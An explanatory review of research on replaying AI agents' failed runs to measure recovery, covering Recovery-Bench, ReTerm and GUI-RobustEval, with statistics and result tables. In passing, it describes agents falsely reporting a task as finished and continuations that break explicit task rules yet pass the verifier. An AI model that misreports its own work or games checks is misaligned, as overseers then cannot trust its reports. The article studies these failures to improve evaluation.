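# Harvesting and replaying naturally occurring agent failures to measure recovery

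## What it means to harvest and replay an agent's failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. This software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model a task and a view of a computer, carries out each command or mouse click the model returns, and shows it the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops or runs out of steps. Agents repair code through a command line, fill in spreadsheets on a desktop, and change settings on a phone. Their mistakes can have lasting effects because they act on a working machine. For example, if an agent deletes a file by mistake, the file stays deleted as the agent continues.

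Ordinary test scores reveal little about whether an agent can recover from mistakes. Since 2025, several groups have therefore built tests from naturally occurring failures. They collect failed runs, restore the computer to its state at or after the mistake, and let an agent continue from there.

### Tasks, rollouts and verifiers

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and a trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and observations during it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls these a trial and a transcript, and distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end the transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

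A task verifier inspects that outcome and returns pass or fail. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, the verifier is a suite of test programs. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks comes with a written instruction, a container (a sealed, reproducible copy of a small computer system), the tests, and a reference solution that passes them. Desktop tasks may need a longer checklist. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each rollout against a list of yes-or-no criteria and counts it as a success only if it meets every one.

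Most benchmarks start each rollout from the task's untouched initial state, a clean start. An agent can pass from a clean start by making no serious mistake, or by making one and repairing it. If nothing else goes wrong, a careful agent that makes a serious mistake in 20% of its rollouts and never repairs one will pass 80% of the time, and so will a sloppy agent that makes a serious mistake in 60% of its rollouts and repairs two out of three. Someone who has to leave an agent alone with a long job would want to know which kind it is.

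Counting the repairs in ordinary trajectories is a possible but inefficient way to measure recovery. As Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AndroidFlux*, a test set for phone agents, failure states appear only by chance, reaching each one takes a whole rollout, and the final score covers the entire rollout, including steps unrelated to recovery. Agents are also hard to compare this way, since two agents working separately will fail in different ways.

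### From a failed run to a test case

This section uses one invented example throughout. A task asks an agent to move a small web service to a new port and change nothing else. The settings are in a forty-line configuration file, which the agent prints to the screen at step 3. At step 4 it mistypes a path and gets an error message, which only wastes a step. At step 6 it tries to add a line to the file but uses the command that replaces the contents, so the file now holds only the new port number. The running service still has the old settings in memory, so nothing looks wrong until step 12, when the agent restarts the service and it can no longer find its database. The agent treats the database as the cause, reinstalls a driver, and reports at step 15 that it has finished. The verifier requests a record on the new port, gets none, and fails the run.

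To collect these failures, researchers run one or more source agents on many tasks from a clean start and keep only the rollouts that failed, which form the failure pool. Human annotators, or a language model whose labels humans have checked, then go through each trajectory and mark the step where it went wrong. A test that hands over the run at its end doesn't need this label.

The researchers then restore the environment, either by running the recorded actions again from the start of the task (action replay) or by loading a saved copy of the machine (a snapshot). Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), who train terminal agents on their own failures in *ReTerm*, pause the virtual machine and take the snapshot before the verifier runs, so that the saved state doesn't include the verifier's changes.

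The researchers also rebuild the conversation by giving the target agent, the one under test, the original instruction and usually some record of the steps so far. Agents write clicks and keystrokes in different formats, so the record may need translating. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, store every step of their desktop trajectories in a common executable form and convert it into each agent's own format at test time. The target agent then takes control and works until it stops or reaches its step limit, and the verifier scores the final state as it would after a clean start.

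Ideally the researchers restore the same state and repeat this several times, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 rollouts on a set of 500 coding tasks, running each configuration on the whole set ten times. Rollouts of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Depending on the configuration, the score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero did not remove the variation.

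A harvested failure is a mistake that an agent made during ordinary work, and experimenters only choose which of these mistakes to use. Experimenters who plant errors instead choose a run and insert a mistake that they have designed or provoked.

### Who takes over

If the source agent and the target agent are the same model, the test is a self-takeover. It comes closest to measuring whether an agent would have recovered on its own. The drawback is that each agent faces a different test, made up of its own failures, and the few tasks a strong agent fails may be the hardest.

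In a cross-agent takeover, a different model continues the run. All the target agents can then start from the same states, but each has to read a history it did not write and recover from a mistake it might never have made. Lim and colleagues point out that this also happens outside the laboratory, in systems that save money by giving easy tasks to small agents and passing the unfinished job to a stronger model when the small one stalls.

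### The two parts of a failure state

Xie and colleagues represent a recovery task as a triple (x, h, s), where x is the instruction, h is the interaction history of the failed attempt, and s is the state in which that attempt left the environment. The instruction is the same as in a clean start, but the history in the agent's context and the state of the environment make this a failure state.

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for restoring agents' environments after crashes during training, divides the environment into the file system, the running programs and whatever lies in external systems. It requires that the files, running programs and model context all come from the same point in the run. In the web service example, the configuration file is ruined at step 8, but the running service still uses the old settings. If a researcher restored the files and started the service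 afresh, the fault would show at once, and the test would be much easier. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical, so a researcher cannot rely on the screen to confirm that a state is right.

The history can help or mislead the target agent. In the example, the printout from step 3 contains all forty lines of the lost file, so an agent that has it can copy them back, while an agent without it must look for a backup. But from step 12 onwards, the history also contains the false diagnosis that the database is at fault.

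Studies disagree on whether an agent does better when it sees the earlier agent's history. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, tested agents on failed terminal tasks. The agents received the damaged environment alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full action history. They performed worst with the full history. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found that the full history helped on coding tasks. They froze a repository at 181 points in one agent's work and gave it to successor agents with and without the earlier agent's trace. For three successor models, the full trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points and cut the median number of agent events (actions and tool results) by 57–59%.

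A likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies used different kinds of histories. Letta kept only attempts that had run to the end and failed. KC and Budathoki interrupted their agent at fixed moments, such as its first edit to the source code, whether or not the run was heading for failure. In 61 of their 181 cases, the repository was already correct. They also told the successor in its prompts to treat the earlier record as evidence to check. The already-correct cases don't fully explain the disagreement, because context also raised completion in the 110 unfinished cases. Researchers who report a recovery score should therefore state what they gave the target agent to read and what they told it about that material.

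### Four meanings of "the failure point"

Researchers who restore a run "at the failure" may mean different moments. Lim and colleagues mark the first error, the earliest action that does not advance the task. In this run, that is the mistyped path at step 4, though it damaged nothing. Hu and colleagues look for the root-cause step, here step 6, which is the earliest action that the agent never undoes and before which the task was still solvable. The takeover depth is the number of steps replayed after the root-cause step before the target agent takes control.

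| Where the target agent takes over | In the example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| After the first error | After step 4 | Lim and colleagues |
| After the root-cause step | After step 6 (depth 0) | Bu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues |
| Some steps later | After step 9 (depth 3) | Bu and colleagues up to depth 5, Hu and colleagues up to depth 25 |
| At the end of the run | After step 15 | Letta, Xie and colleagues |

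The choice of starting point considerably affects the difficulty. After step 6, the overwriting command is the last thing in the history and the service is still up. After step 15, the service is down, reinstalling a driver has changed the machine a second time, and the history ends with a claim of success. Long runs complicate recovery further because many agents keep only their most recent observations. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the limit is 20 screenshots, so at the greatest depth the agent's context no longer includes the screenshot from the moment of the mistake, though the damage is still on the machine.

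### Recovery rate and the cost of the error

Suppose a researcher has M failure states and continues each of them N times, and c_j of the continuations from state j complete the task. The recovery rate is the average of the success shares:

R = (1/M) × (c_1/N + c_2/N + … + c_M/N)

Bu and colleagues call this kind of measure the post-error success rate. Bang and colleagues report a different measure, Success@K, which rises with K because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed. An agent that recovers in 30% of single attempts has an 83% chance of recovering at least once in five independent attempts.

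The recovery rate counts only completed tasks, so a target agent that restores the configuration file immediately but then enters the wrong port number scores zero. The measure is also lenient in one way, because the verifier checks only what its designers thought to check. An agent that writes a new file with just the port and the database address would pass, even though 38 other settings are lost.

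Since completing the task includes all the work that remained to be done, a low recovery rate may simply reflect a hard task. The remedy is to subtract. If S is the same target agent's success rate from a clean start on the same tasks, the cost of the error is

C = S − R

Clean-start runs and runs replayed from an error need to be compared on the same tasks, because tasks on which agents go wrong are harder to begin with. In the 2026 results of Lim and colleagues, the phone agent GUI-Owl-7B passed 61% of all 116 tasks in the underlying benchmark from a clean start, but only 46% of the 80 tasks from which they had harvested errors. When it started from the first error on those 80 tasks, it passed 30%. The error therefore lowered the pass rate by 16 points on the same tasks, whereas a comparison with the full benchmark would make the drop look like 31 points.

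C can even be negative. Another model in the same results, Gemma-4-31B, passed 30 of the 80 tasks from a clean start and 34 from the first error. The four-task difference could easily be chance, but a real gain is possible because the target agent inherits the correct steps before the mistake as well as the mistake itself. C therefore combines the benefit of those steps with the damage from the mistake. To separate the two, Lim and colleagues also restore the state one step before the error, with the history up to that point, and compare continuations from there.

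In the web service example, a researcher restores the machine and the history as they stood after step 6 and lets the target agent continue ten times. Three continuations succeed, so the recovery rate is 30%. From a clean start, the same agent succeeds in six rollouts out of ten, so the clean-start rate is 60%. The error therefore lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points.

Ten runs are very few, however. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that the usual error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for small samples. They recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one. By Wilson's formula, the 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten runs, and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. Newcombe's hybrid score method combines these into an interval of −12 to +60 points for the drop in success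 rate due to the error, so the experiment has not established that the agent does worse after the overwrite than from a clean start. With a hundred runs in each condition and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 16 to 42 points.

Those hundred runs would still concern only one overwritten file. With a fixed budget, a researcher must choose between running each state many times and covering more states. Hu and colleagues chose coverage, building 2,250 takeover states and running each once per test condition, because they reasoned that an agent in real use gets no restarts. This gives a usable average, but one failed run can't show whether a particular state was hopeless or the agent was unlucky. The 2,250 states also come from only 619 failed rollouts, so many share the same mistake, and an error bar that treated them as independent would be too narrow. Lim and colleagues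 face a similar problem when many models attempt the same episode. For their comparison of repair methods, they compute the error bar by resampling whole episodes instead of individual runs.

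## Handing over the end of a failed terminal session: Recovery-Bench and ReTerm

The simplest way to turn a failed run into a test case is to have the target agent take over where the run ended. In the web service example, the agent would start after step 15 and inherit everything the failed run left behind.

### Recovery-Bench

Letta published *Recovery-Bench*, an early test of this kind, on 27 August 2025. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2025) presented it that December at *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle*, a workshop at the large machine learning conference NeurIPS.

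The source agent, OpenAI's small 2024 model gpt-4o-mini, attempted tasks from the original Terminal-Bench from a clean start, and Letta kept the failed rollouts. Five other models then took over: OpenAI's GPT-5, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores show how models performed in the summer of 2025.

The models passed 26.3% of tasks on average in the original Terminal-Bench setting and 11.2% when starting from gpt-4o-mini's failures, a relative drop of 57%. Their ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery despite a clean-start score of only 20.2%, which the average implies was fourth of the five. The model with the lowest clean-start score, o4-mini, recovered much better than GPT-4.1. Letta concluded that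 recovery is an "orthogonal capability" that ordinary scores do not predict.

### Two averages over different tasks

The two averages cover different tasks. The 26.3% is for all of Terminal-Bench, while the 11.2% is only for tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, which are probably harder than average. To measure how much the inherited failure lowers the average, Letta would need S, the clean-start average on those tasks alone, which it does not report.

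Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose gpt-4o-mini passed a share p of all the tasks, and the five other models passed every one of those too. Their clean-start average on the remaining tasks would then be

S = (26.3% − p) / (1 − p)

This is the lowest value S can take for a given p. If gpt-4o-mini passed 5% of the tasks, S would be at least 22.4%. If it passed 10%, S would be at least 18.1%, and the inherited failures might have lowered the score by as little as 7 points instead of 15. The choice of tasks could explain the whole drop only if gpt-4o-mini passed 17%, close to GPT-5's 20.2%. That is unlikely for a model Letta picked because it was weak. The inherited failures therefore probably lowered the scores, but by an unknown amount.

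The rank changes are also less certain than they look. Claude 4 Sonnet may have earned part of its lead on the easy tasks that the recovery set leaves out. GPT-5 scored surprisingly low from a clean start, possibly because the harness suited it badly; Tan, Lin and colleagues write only that it "underperforms in our clean settings". The choice of harness can affect scores substantially. When Xie and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B on a later version of Terminal-Bench, it scored between 15.7% and 22.5% depending on which of four harnesses they used. If a harness handicapped GPT-5 more from a clean start than in a takeover, the ranking would change without any difference in the ability to recover. Models also complete only 11.2% of the recovery tasks on average, so a handful of tasks could reorder the list.

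A ranking also does not show how well any method works. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If one recovery method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, then in a paired trial the better method succeeds alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the worse one succeeds alone with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Success rates of 20% and 10% give the same probabilities, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A record of which method is ahead therefore cannot distinguish the two good methods from the two poor ones, however many trials a researcher runs.

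Xu and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Recovery-Bench. They took 12 of its failed states and had three versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from July 2026, continue from each by retrying, verifying the current result or replacing the earlier agent. They ran every combination of state, version and action eight times, for 864 episodes. For the Luna version, separate single trials agreed on the best action in 85.4% of comparisons, but the actions chosen this way succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The trials agreed because all three actions had failed and so tied for best.

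Only 47 of the 864 episodes earned any reward. In 487 episodes the model failed to follow the experiment's protocol, and all but one of those scored zero, so the low total doesn't show that a year of progress had done nothing for recovery. Of the 364 episodes that reached the verifier, 46 (12.6%) earned a reward. That rate isn't comparable to Letta's 11.2%, because it comes from 12 states, leaves out more than half of the episodes, and counts any reward above zero as a success.

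### Context pollution

Letta attributes the low recovery scores to context pollution, its term for what a failure leaves behind in an agent's working context, including wrong actions, misleading reasoning and a damaged environment. The term covers both parts of a failure state, and Letta used its three test conditions to separate them.

Agents given only the damaged environment did considerably worse than in the original setting. They did worse still when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. Comparing these three conditions is sounder than comparing the 26.3% and 11.2% scores, because the underlying failures stay the same and only the text changes. But Letta published the order without the scores, so readers can't tell whether the history lowered them by one point or eight.

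*Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this result. When a language model's context contains a wrong solution to a reasoning problem, its next attempt tends towards errors with a similar structure. Telling the model the solution is wrong does not remove the effect. Extra training and cleaning up the context both reduce it, but neither fully restores the model's performance with an empty context. In the web service example, an agent that has read about the supposed database fault would be more likely to keep working on drivers, even after being told the repair failed.

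The history can also contain evidence that the agent cannot get elsewhere. In the coding study by KC and Budathoki, where context helped, some of the largest gains came after the first agent had seen a test fail and made one edit in response. Access to the earlier work at those points raised the share of solved tasks by up to 12.9 percentage points for one successor model and 19.4 for another. The successor could see which check had failed and why the file had changed, neither of which is visible from the repository alone. A terminal run that ends in a mistaken claim of success may contain no failed test, only the agent's confident description of the wrong problem.

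Recovery-Bench has no condition in which an agent sees the history of a failure but starts in an untouched environment. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition with AI agents controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of its 40 tasks contains a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. On 34 of the tasks, the simulator resets the scene after a failed attempt, and either the same agent tries again with its full history or a fresh agent tries with none. The agents did consistently better with the history.

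The LEAF result doesn't contradict Letta's, because the robot agents had reason to distrust their first approach. They were told the attempt had failed, and the designers had made sure that the usual strategy would fail again. The models were also more than a year newer. Together, the studies suggest that a history helps when it shows why an attempt failed and hurts when it mainly contains a wrong explanation. Testing this would require varying the contents of the history while keeping the failure states and target agents the same.

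### ReTerm: learning from failed sessions

If models handle inherited failures badly, developers can try to train them on such failures. Xie and colleagues did this in *ReTerm*, published in October 2026. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt many synthetic terminal tasks several times each. For every failed attempt, they kept the interaction history and a snapshot.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from each restored snapshot as a teacher. It was told that the attempt had failed, but received no details of the hidden tests. It was instructed to inspect what the failed attempt had left behind, work out again from the original task what success required, and diagnose the failure. It then had to decide whether to keep, repair, isolate or discard each inherited file or setting. The teacher also had to write its own new test and could not rely on the failed agent's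 tests. This guards against context pollution, since tests written by the failed agent may check for the wrong thing.

Four filters then removed unsuitable continuations:

- The verifier filter kept only continuations that completed the task.
- The format filter removed those with malformed messages or tool calls.
- The compliance filter removed those that broke an explicit rule in the task, even if the final result passed.
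- The efficiency filter removed those in which the teacher kept repeating a failed command without a meaningful change.

Simple programmed rules handled the first two filters. For the compliance and efficiency filters, rules flagged suspicious cases and another language model reviewed them. About 10,000 recoveries remained, and nearly 88% took no more than 32 turns. These are examples of how to repair a failure, but they can't be used to measure how often repair is possible, because the verifier filter discards every case the teacher could not fix.

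Xie and colleagues used about 6,000 of the recoveries for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text. Qwen3.5-9B received the task, its own failed history and a short notice that the attempt had failed, and learned to predict the teacher's continuation. The researchers computed the training error only on the teacher's words, so the model did not learn to imitate its old mistakes. They left out the teacher's long instructions so that the model would not depend on them.

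### Why a fixed failure pool goes stale

The remaining 4,000 cases supplied tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common technique that has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

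Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

A fixed failure pool becomes less useful as this training proceeds. Xie and colleagues point out that the recoveries they used for fine-tuning came from the original model's mistakes, while the model in training gradually makes different ones. For example, it may stop mistyping paths and get far enough into a task to misconfigure a server, but a pool from the old model would contain many mistyped paths and few misconfigured servers. The old states also become too easy. Once the model recovers from a state 95% of the time, all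 16 attempts succeed in 44% of groups (0.95^16 ≈ 0.44), and those groups are wasted.

ReTerm keeps collecting failures from the model as it changes during training. In each update, the model makes 16 attempts at each of eight ordinary tasks. For every task with at least one failed attempt, the system picks one failure and saves its history and environment as a recovery task. The model can later make 16 separate attempts from that saved state. Each update also includes two of these recovery tasks, for 160 attempts in total.

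The saved recovery tasks go into a queue of limited size. The system uses the newest tasks first and discards the oldest when the queue is full. One update can add up to eight recovery tasks but trains on only two, so the model mostly practises on recent mistakes. When an update produces few or no failures, the system can use older recovery tasks instead of running extra tasks to find new failures. Xie and colleagues did not train a version with a fixed pool for comparison, so the size of the queue's benefit is unknown.

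Test designers can't use this remedy as freely, because if they replace the failure states whenever models improve, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones. But a test that keeps its old states, as with the gpt-4o-mini failures in Recovery-Bench, gradually becomes less representative of the mistakes that current models make.

### How much of the gain comes from recovery training

Xie and colleagues tested the trained model on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, always from a clean start. The last column gives their percentages as approximate numbers of tasks.

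| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's recoveries | 25.8% | 23 |
| Standard GRPO in place of ReTerm's version | 28.0% | 25 |
| Full ReTerm | 34.8% | 31 |

These results are for a small model on an ageing test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected faults in 28 of its 89 tasks that May. By mid-year, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program led the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for the corrected version with a score of 83.4%. A harder version 3.0 has since been released because strong models had saturated many of the earlier tasks.

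The overall improvement from 20.2% to 34.8% looks real. If each score comes from a single pass over the tasks, Newcombe's method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 27 points for the difference. The trained model also beat the original by 6.7 to 12.4 points under three other harnesses, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 45.2% to 58.4%.

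It is much harder to say how much of the 5.6-point gain from fine-tuning is due to practice at recovery. The examples came from a much stronger model and would have taught Qwen3.5-9B a good deal about terminals whatever their starting point. The researchers did not train a second model on solutions by the same teacher that began from a clean start, which they would have needed to isolate the value of starting from failures.

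The more relevant comparison is between standard GRPO and ReTerm's version, which differ by 6.8 points, or about six tasks. The same statistical method gives an interval of about −7 to +20 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues also don't state whether the standard version had the same 160 attempts per update. Even if the difference is real, the model may have improved at the task itself without becoming better at repairing mistakes. A recovery task can begin with much of the work already done, so a model that almost never completes the task from the beginning may sometimes complete it from there, which gives GRPO a mixture of successes and failures to learn from.

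The mathematics results also suggest that the model learned something more general. The trained model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, against 73.3% for the original, even though these competition problems involve no damaged computer environment to repair. The model may have become better at checking its own reasoning, which would also help with recovery, or better at reasoning overall.

To measure recovery more directly, Xie and colleagues examined the models' Terminal-Bench runs for five kinds of error: choosing the wrong approach (planning), misusing commands (tool use), producing faulty files or code (implementation), failing to detect a problem (verification), and wasting time or steps (resource management). They used a language model to judge whether the agent had recovered from each kind, and people checked its judgments. The model trained with ReTerm recovered more often than the standard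 GRPO model in all five categories, but its recovery rate was at most 32% in every category except tool use.

Unlike the recovery rate R, these rates can count a recovery from a faulty command even if the agent then fails the task for another reason. The judge could label an error unresolved only if it contributed to the run's failure, so a run that passed could have no unresolved errors. Part of ReTerm's advantage in all five categories may therefore just reflect its higher pass rate. The models also met different errors, because each worked through its own runs.

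A cleaner test would restore the same failure states for both models and count how many tasks each one completes. Xie and colleagues made this comparison for five states from the original model's runs, which they selected as illustrations, one for each kind of error. In one, the task was to start a virtual machine that accepts remote logins on port 2222. The original model had launched the machine badly and left it stopped but still holding the port, so the next launch failed. The model trained with standard GRPO kept changing processor and display settings and getting the same port error. The ReTerm model found that the abandoned virtual machine was using the port, shut it down and launched a new one that worked.

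In another case, the original model had repeatedly deleted and rebuilt a code repository while setting up a web server. The standard GRPO model inherited that history and deleted the repository several more times. The ReTerm model first checked which parts of the setup already worked. It kept the repository, started the two services that were not running, and reset a locked password that was blocking remote access.

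## Resuming desktop tasks a few steps after the decisive mistake: GUI-RobustEval

When a target agent takes over at the end of a failed run and scores poorly, we can't tell whether the original mistake or the source agent's later actions kept it from recovering. Bu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud built a test called GUI-RobustEval, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, in which the target agent takes over no more than five steps after the root-cause step. The agents work through a graphical user interface (GUI), looking at screenshots of a desktop and responding with clicks and keystrokes.

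### From 1,500 failed runs to 1,216 test cases

The failures come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop, each with a program that checks the result. Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 failed trajectories from 12 source agents, ranging from small open models such as OpenCUA-7B to OpenAI's o3. Human annotators located the root-cause step in each trajectory and labeled it with one or more of 11 error types.

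In one of these runs, the agent had to record processor statistics in a file on the desktop. It typed a suitable command but gave a file name without a path, so the file was saved in the home directory. The annotators classed this as an incorrect parameter. In another run, an agent had to export a slide as an image called res.png. It opened the export window, chose the right format and pressed Save without entering the name, which counts as a missed step.

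To create a test case, the system loads a snapshot of the untouched machine and replays the recorded actions to depth 0, 1, 3 or 5. The target agent then continues from that point, with the replayed actions converted into its own format and supplied as its history. If every failure supplied all four depths, the 1,216 cases come from 304 failures, about a fifth of those collected. With a sample of that size, a model's score at one depth is uncertain by roughly 5 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

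The human work took seven eight-hour days, or about two minutes per trajectory if one person did it all. Language models did part of the analysis. Bu and colleagues checked their automatic judges against people but do not report how often two annotators agreed on the root-cause step. If an annotator picks the wrong step, the depth is also wrong.

### Cleaning the history

Before the replay, annotators correct any unrelated mistakes that precede the root-cause step. In the web service example, they would correct the mistyped path at step 4 but keep the overwritten file at step 6. Without this cleaning, a target agent might repair the labelled mistake and still fail because of an earlier one, and the researchers would count the failure against the wrong error type. Hu and colleagues later cleaned their histories in the same way.

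The central mistake still occurred naturally, but the edited run around it is partly the annotators' work. Real mistakes can cluster, for instance when an agent has misunderstood how the machine is laid out. In a cleaned history, the agent makes only one mistake, which may make it easier to spot. It may also be harder to spot, since an earlier visible mistake might have made the target agent more alert.

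Annotators also have to decide which mistakes are unrelated. In one failure, an agent had to install an extension in a code editor from a file on disk. It opened the Extensions view but didn't notice, so it tried to click the icon again and hit the File menu instead. It then searched that menu for an install command and opened the extension as an ordinary document. Bu and colleagues treat the whole chain as one compositional error. An annotator who judged the second click to be a separate slip would have repaired it, and the rest of the chain might never have happened.

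The cleaning stops at the root-cause step. Later steps are the source agent's own, including any further mistakes, so a case at depth 5 may contain more damage than one at depth 1.

### Does depth 0 include the mistake?

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two incompatible ways. In their method section, the system always replays the root-cause step and then d more steps, so depth 0 in the web service example would be the moment after step 6, when the configuration file is already ruined. But their experimental section and appendix define depth 0 as the verified-correct prefix, which would end after step 5, with the file intact.

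An example in Bu and colleagues' conference slides supports the appendix. The task is to stop Chrome from opening a particular website when it starts. The source agent has chosen the correct setting by step 3 but then takes five needless actions, steps 4 to 8. The slides label the takeover after step 8 as depth 5. Since step 4 is the first wrong action, depth here is the number of wrong steps replayed, and depth 0 would contain none. However, another slide repeats the definition from the method section. The code could resolve the discrepancy, but on 27 May 2026 their public repository still listed the benchmark as "in preparation".

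The scores are also consistent with the appendix. Across the 12 models in the main results, the average score falls 8.4 points from depth 0 to depth 1, about 3.5 points at each of the next two steps, and about 1.4 points at each of the last two. A mistake between depth 0 and depth 1 would be expected to produce a large first drop, but a mistake that quickly makes things worse could produce the same pattern.

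The appendix is therefore more likely to be right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Lim and colleagues list the benchmark as starting only after the error, which agrees with the method section. If the appendix is right, the depth-0 scores are a control that measures how often an agent finishes the task from a correct, partly completed state. In that case, only the other three depths measure recovery, and depth 1 corresponds to what Hu and colleagues call depth 0. If the method section is right, all four depths measure recovery and there is no control.

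### Success and awareness

The table shows the share of tasks that seven of the models completed from each depth, averaged over three runs. Each run was limited to 50 steps, including the replayed ones. Apart from RoTS-32B, which Bu and colleagues trained, these are 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Target agent | Awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
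| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |

GPT 5.1's score falls from 23.4% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues suggest that such declines likely occur because the machine's state moves further from the goal and the longer faulty history misleads the agent.

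These scores can't be compared with ordinary OSWorld results because the target agents inherit correct steps that people have checked, and the mix of tasks is different. For example, Qwen3-VL-Plus passed 35.2% of all OSWorld tasks from a clean start but 46.1% at depth 1, after another agent's decisive mistake. Calculating C, the amount by which the error lowers the score, would require a clean-start score on the same tasks. If the appendix is right about depth 0, though, the depth-0 score is a better baseline because it also holds the inherited correct steps constant.

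The awareness column shows how often the agent recognised that something had gone wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus judges this from only the first thought the agent writes after taking over. It agreed with human judges on at least 96% of samples from each of three agents. Qwen3-VL-Plus also has the highest awareness score in the table, but favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because it agreed with human judges just as often on its own outputs.

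GPT 5.1 recognizes the error in about 34% of cases both alone and with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click on the screen, but it completes more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B. Bu and colleagues conclude that separating planning from clicking makes recovery more effective at the same level of error awareness. However, the gap in task completion is just as wide at depth 0, and both versions lose about half their score by depth 5. If depth 0 is free of errors, Jedi-7B makes GPT 5.1 better at desktop work in general, and the table shows little sign of a special benefit for recovery.

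Bu and colleagues also call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but their results don't quite support this, at least for awareness as they measure it. GUI-Owl-7B showed awareness in only 5.9% of cases but completed an average of 11.4% of tasks from depths 1, 3 and 5. An agent may notice the problem a few steps later, or correct it without commenting. Hu and colleagues therefore count awareness at any point after the takeover.

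The uncertainty about depth 0 also affects this measure. If the awareness score is an average over all four depths, and a quarter of the cases contain no mistake, an agent that noticed every error and raised no false alarms would score only 75%. Qwen3-VL-Plus would then have noticed up to 87% of the errors.

### Which mistakes are hardest to repair

Bu and colleagues also broke down the success rates by error type, averaging over five strong agents and all depths. The second column gives the number of failures, and one failure can appear under several types.

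| Error type | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop when the goal is met or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Misunderstanding the user's goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Entering or choosing a wrong value | 36 | 22.8% |
| Choosing a poor strategy through lack of knowledge | 31 | 22.9% |
| Using an unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
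| Skipping a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Aiming a correct action at the wrong spot | 105 | 35.2% |
| Taking an action that changes nothing | 68 | 42.6% |
| Clicking the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Typing the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |

Agents recover far more often from execution errors than from mistakes about what to do. A wrong click usually changes the next screenshot in an obvious way, and one more click may undo it. But if an agent edits the wrong spreadsheet column, the screen can look normal, and the next agent has to reread the instruction to see the problem, then undo the edits and make the right ones.

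The exact order is less reliable, especially at the top, where the lowest rate is based on 13 failures. Harder tasks may also produce more planning mistakes, in which case task difficulty would explain part of the difference. The averages include depth 0, so if those cases contain no error, the true recovery rates are lower than the table suggests.

For 300 of the failed runs, annotators marked the earliest step at which someone could identify the root cause. Bu and colleagues found that many errors became visible only after several steps, whereas the recovery examples in existing training data mostly concern errors that are visible at once. They plot the distribution of these delays but don't state a median. In the longer workflows that Hu and colleagues studied, the median delay was 17 steps.

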